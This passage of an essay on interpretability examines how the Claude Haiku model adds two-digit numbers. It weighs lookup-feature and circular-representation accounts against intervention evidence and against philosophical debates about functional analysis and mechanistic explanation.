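Such errors don't prove that a model carries digits. A model that wrote the leading digits first, from a rough estimate of the total, would make errors in the same places. This is because 89 and 90 are almost the same size but begin with different digits.

Behaviour can still help to test Haiku's own account. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends studying edge cases and breakdowns for the "signatures" of particular algorithms. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the last digit is known to be 5, an estimate less than 5 away from the true total is enough to pick out 95. A worse estimate could produce either 85 or 105. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, but has no similar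 reason to get 105. If Haiku's rare mistakes on such sums were too high by ten as often as too low, that would be evidence against carrying.

### From a feature to an operation

The lookup features depend partly on the tool that found them. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature switched on for both 1+4 and 2+3. The same four contributions also make up the totals for 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature must switch on for at least one of these, even though neither equals 5. A feature therefore cannot detect a sum directly from the two numbers, and an intermediate step is needed. Haiku's own units also apply a simple rule to a total, so Haiku probably needs this step too. The particular set of lookup features is less certain, and Ameisen and colleagues say that theirs may not be the most economical way to divide up the computation.

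Hu and colleagues also distinguish information that a network represents from information that it uses. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

A carry presents the same problem. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes on a language model's activations while it did three-digit sums, and by layer 19 the probes detected carries in every column almost perfectly. By the same layer, probes could also read off the sum. Given the digits of the sum and of the two numbers, one can recover the carry by subtraction, which for the tens in 36 + 59 gives 9 − 3 − 5 = 1. The carry could therefore be a by-product of the answer instead of a step towards it, so the result does not clearly support Haiku's story, even for this other model.

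To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change it. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) did this with circuits for separate digits. It took the units-digit circuit's activity from 347+415=762, where the units produce a carry, and put it into 347+231=578, where they don't. The answer should become 582 if the circuit passes on a carry and 572 if it doesn't. The study interprets its results as further evidence for circuits specific to each digit position. But an answer of 582 would have been ambiguous. A model that combined an estimate of size with a last digit would also give 582, without carrying, because it is the number ending in 2 closest to 578.

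Researchers can know that a feature affects a model's answer without knowing what operation it performs. Ameisen and colleagues studied Haiku adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they reversed the activity of the features for the number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. One explanation is that the model now added 9 to itself, since 9+9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, since 6+6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading much into these numbers. The results show that the features affect the last digit, but leave some doubt about how they do so.

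Swapping one feature for another gave clearer evidence. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active when Haiku predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature looks up the last digit of a sum.

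### How the two paths combine

Even if we know what each path does, one could depend on the other's result, or both could run in parallel. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for either last digit, the rest of the last-digit path weakened and the estimate of size stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. The paths therefore seem to run in parallel until late in the model.

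They could then produce an exact answer simply by adding their scores. As an illustration, suppose that the last-digit path adds 3 points to every number ending in 5, and that the size path takes off half a point for each step away from 92:

| Candidate | Last digit | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 105 | 3 | −6.5 | −3.5 |

On its own, the size path would produce 92, and the last-digit path could not distinguish between 85, 95 and 105. Without the last-digit path, the numbers near 92 would all have similar scores. This fits the finding that reversing the lookup feature spread Haiku's answer over a range of about five numbers.

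Hu and colleagues would test such dependencies by disturbing particular paths. Researchers could copy the size path's activity from 21+12=33 into 36+59, leaving the last-digit path alone. If the scores simply add, the answer should be the number ending in 5 nearest to 33, which is 35. If something passes a carry from 6+9 to the tens, the tens digit should be 2+1+1=4, and the answer should be 45.

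How the parts combine also depends on the rest of the prompt. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly answers 27. The features for 4+5 push it towards saying "9", but they also feed into features that use 9 as an intermediate step. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, strengthen the use of 9 as an intermediate step. An explanation of how Haiku answers 36+59 therefore has to include whatever makes the sum the final answer rather than an intermediate step.

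### What stays the same

Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays constant, and the first place to look is other sums. Ameisen and colleagues checked all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Among the features active on at least ten of these sums, most connections made sense given the sums each feature responded to. Their 18-layer model had a similar structure. Outside arithmetic, the feature for 6 and 9 was active on a table of astronomical measurements, where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had begun at minute 6. Haiku predicted that the latest period would end at minute 45.

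These cases make it much less likely that the lookup feature is peculiar to one prompt. They also reveal another gap, because Haiku must first recognise that a citation or a table calls for addition, and Lindsey and colleagues leave explaining how it does so to future work.

Features may not be the most stable level of description. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different features that lie in much the same subspaces (sets of directions in the activations). If transcoders behave the same way, a second transcoder might divide Haiku's addition into different lookup features but preserve the larger structure.

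### What the lookup feature represents

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the internal state the *vehicle* of a representation and what it represents the *content*. In Haiku, the vehicle is the pattern of activity that the transcoder picks out, which researchers can suppress or replace without knowing its content. "A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is a claim about content, and it needs a standard by which it could be right or wrong.

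One standard for content is what activates the vehicle. The bare sums suggest that the content is a pair of written digits, but the *Polymer* citation counts against this because it doesn't contain the year 1959 or 1960. Another standard is what the vehicle does. It promotes numbers ending in 5, so perhaps its content is just "the next number ends in 5". That would give it the same content as a feature for 7 and 8, and would ignore that such features are used in intermediate steps. Some philosophers instead look for a structural correspondence, in which relations between internal states match relations between the things they represent. A single lookup feature has too little structure for this, but a set of number representations might have enough.

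The content that best fits the evidence is the last digits of two quantities to be added, even if the text doesn't mention both. This interpretation considers both causes and effects, which fits Williams and colleagues' definition of a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information and so drive appropriate behaviour. By that definition, decoding a carry from the model doesn't show that the model represents one.

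### Lookup tables or circles?

Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis, and other researchers have chosen different parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied single units and explained arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which many units respond to simple patterns and their effects add up. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same when they used features as the parts.

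Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), describe how GPT-J, an older language model, represents each number using nine values. One value gives the number's position along a line, and the other eight are its coordinates on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They propose that the model adds with the Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a small transformer.

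On the circle that repeats every 10, the last digits 6 and 9 lie at 216 and 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, 36 and 59 lie at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so a slightly imprecise reading gives only the approximate size. On the first circle they are 36 degrees apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of this method. But some important features in their graphs, such as those for numbers beginning with 9, can't be described with circles.

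Williams and colleagues think a decomposition should be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, so they would not assume that one of these descriptions has to be the right one. Interpretability researchers often hope to find a network's "true" features, and worry when a larger sparse autoencoder splits one feature into several. Biologists, by contrast, study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. A description can still be mistaken; for example, the claim that Haiku carries the 1 is mistaken if it predicts the wrong results.

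In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a more detailed way to compare explanations. They list "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. *Accuracy* is the probability that an explanation $E$ gives to the data it was designed to fit, and *fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to data that became available later. *Co-explanation* measures how well it ties observations together:

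$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose that, according to an explanation, swapping a feature has a 50% chance of changing the answer to a sum and a 50% chance of changing the year in a citation. If the two effects are independent, the probability that both occur is 25%. If they always occur together because they depend on the same feature, that probability is 50%. The ratio of 50% to 25% is 2, which is one bit of co-explanation.

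An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small edit to it would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. The table applies some of the virtues to the two accounts.

| Virtue | Lookup features | Circles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fits most of the interventions on Haiku, but not the answer 91 | Fits activations in GPT-J closely, but misses some of Haiku's features |
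| Simplicity | Needs an entry for each pair of last digits, as well as rough sizes | Needs one rule and a few circles |
| Co-explanation | Links sums, tables and citations | Links all pairs of digits |
| Hard to vary | One entry could change without affecting the rest | Changing the rule would change every answer |
| Fruitfulness | Extends to the change from 1995 to 1998 | Extends to two other language models |

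The circles are simpler and harder to vary, but experiments on Haiku itself support the lookup features. The virtues alone don't determine which of these advantages matters more. Simplicity is also hard to measure, because a number's representation in GPT-J could count as one object or as nine values. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Thompson quotes a philosophical objection that a fixed preference for simplicity is like a broken thermometer that always reads zero, because neither responds to the facts.

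An experiment would be more decisive. If Haiku adds angles, rotating its representation of one number by 36 degrees on the circle of last digits should raise the last digit of every sum by one. If it relies on separate lookup entries, altering the entry for 6 and 9 should not change its answer for 7 plus 8. Both predictions could hold, in which case the lookup features may be how Haiku's layers carry out the rotation.

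### Is a functional analysis an unfinished mechanism?

Philosophers of psychology call an explanation like "estimate the size, look up the last digit and combine the two" a functional analysis. It explains a capacity by simpler capacities and how they are organised, but leaves out the parts that exercise them. Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that functional analyses are incomplete mechanistic explanations, whereas many philosophers had treated them as different in kind. Piccinini calls them "elliptical mechanistic explanations" in *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*. Once someone fills in the missing parts, a functional analysis becomes a full account of a mechanism.

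The philosopher Barberis separates two claims that Piccinini and Craver reject. The first is that functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are distinct kinds of explanation, and the second is that they are autonomous from each other. Autonomy requires distinctness, so refuting the first claim would also refute the second.

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, simplifies Piccinini and Craver's argument to the claim that functional analyses and mechanistic explanations are the same kind of explanation because they represent the same kind of dependencies. Critics object that a functional analysis represents only activities, whereas a mechanistic explanation also represents the things that perform them. Piccinini and Craver answer that activities and things can't exist without each other. The critics accept this but say that one can still describe an activity without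 describing what performs it, especially if different things perform it in different systems.

Rumana thinks the critics are right about general explanations, because the same functional analysis would cover two models that both combine an estimate with a last digit, even if they used very different features. But an explanation of why Haiku produced 95 on one occasion should include everything that made a difference, which includes Haiku's features. Narrower questions need less detail. To explain why Haiku answered 98 instead of 95 after the intervention, it may be enough to say that the last-digit path had lost the 6.

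Haiku's own account of how it adds, that it carries the 1, is evidence against autonomy. The account is a good functional analysis of how people add, but researchers have reason to think it false of Haiku because they examined the parts. However, behaviour alone can sometimes be enough to reject a functional analysis. Rumana describes a 1969 experiment in which Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer "yes" and "no". Without needing to know anything about the brain, Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time, because stopping at a match would have made "yes" faster on average.

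Filling in a sketch may also be harder than it sounds. *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* (2020) points out that psychological and neuroscientific models use different basic concepts, explain different experimental results and are tested differently. Lookup features and circles raise the same difficulty within a single network.

### Explaining why a computation is a good one

Chirimuuta argued in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014) that some computational explanations explain *why* a system computes as it does, which an account of *how* it does so leaves open. One of her examples is divisive normalisation, in which a cell's response is divided by the combined activity of a group of cells. In a simple version, a cell with input 4 in a group whose inputs total 9 responds at 4/(1 + 9) = 0.4. If every input doubles, it responds at 8/(1 + 18), or about 0.42. The cell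 can therefore signal its relative input across a wide range of overall intensities. Neuroscientists have found this computation in several parts of the brain, where different mechanisms may carry it out. Its benefit for coding information helps explain why it is so common, and that benefit doesn't depend on any one mechanism.

A similar explanation might account for Haiku's two paths. A table with an entry for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 100. To estimate the size of the sum, a model could sort each number into one of 20 bands of five, such as 35–39 and 55–59, which takes a table of 400 entries. A number from the first of those bands and a number from the second add up to between 90 and 98, so if the last-digit table gives 5, the sum must be 95. The two tables together have 500 entries, one-twentieth as many as the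 full table.

But this doesn't explain why Haiku fails to carry. The school method needs even fewer entries, 100 for the units and 200 for the tens (100 with a carry and 100 without). However, it has to work out the units before the tens, while an estimate and a last digit can be worked out at the same time. Haiku has a limited number of layers in which to produce each token, so saving steps might matter more than saving entries. Researchers could test this by training small networks with different numbers of layers and seeing whether the deeper ones learn to carry.

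This explanation depends on facts about the network, such as how many layers it has and what each can do, which partly satisfies mechanists. But completing Haiku's graph would not supply the explanation, because even a graph with every feature and attention head would not include a comparison between Haiku's method and the methods it doesn't use.

According to the philosopher Frances Egan, a computational explanation specifies the mathematical function a system computes and shows how computing it helps the system succeed in its surroundings. Haiku's lookup feature helps it predict the year of a *Polymer* article because the journal's volume numbers rise by one each year. The explanation therefore relies on a fact about publishing, and adding more parts to the circuit could not reveal that fact. Egan also treats everyday descriptions of content as a gloss that connects the mathematics to the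 task. For her, "the year of publication" would be a gloss on a state whose mathematical content is a number.

Mechanists can reply, as they do about behaviour, that studying a mechanism includes studying its surroundings. But the more a mechanistic explanation may include, the less Piccinini and Craver's thesis rules out. Rumana suggests that the dispute depends on what a task is. If a task is only whatever a mechanism does, functional analysis adds nothing distinctive, but if a task has its own standard of success, functional analysis includes something that the mechanism doesn't supply. Addition seems to have its own standard, since 95 would be the right answer to 36+59 even if Haiku always answered 85.

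Piccinini and Craver's case is therefore stronger for how Haiku adds than for why its method is efficient or why addition gives the right year. A team that had inferred the two paths from Haiku's mistakes would still need to find the features to repair a faulty sum or notice that the inference was wrong. But researchers would learn more about whether the next model will add in the same way by training networks of different depths than by tracing Haiku's circuit in finer detail.
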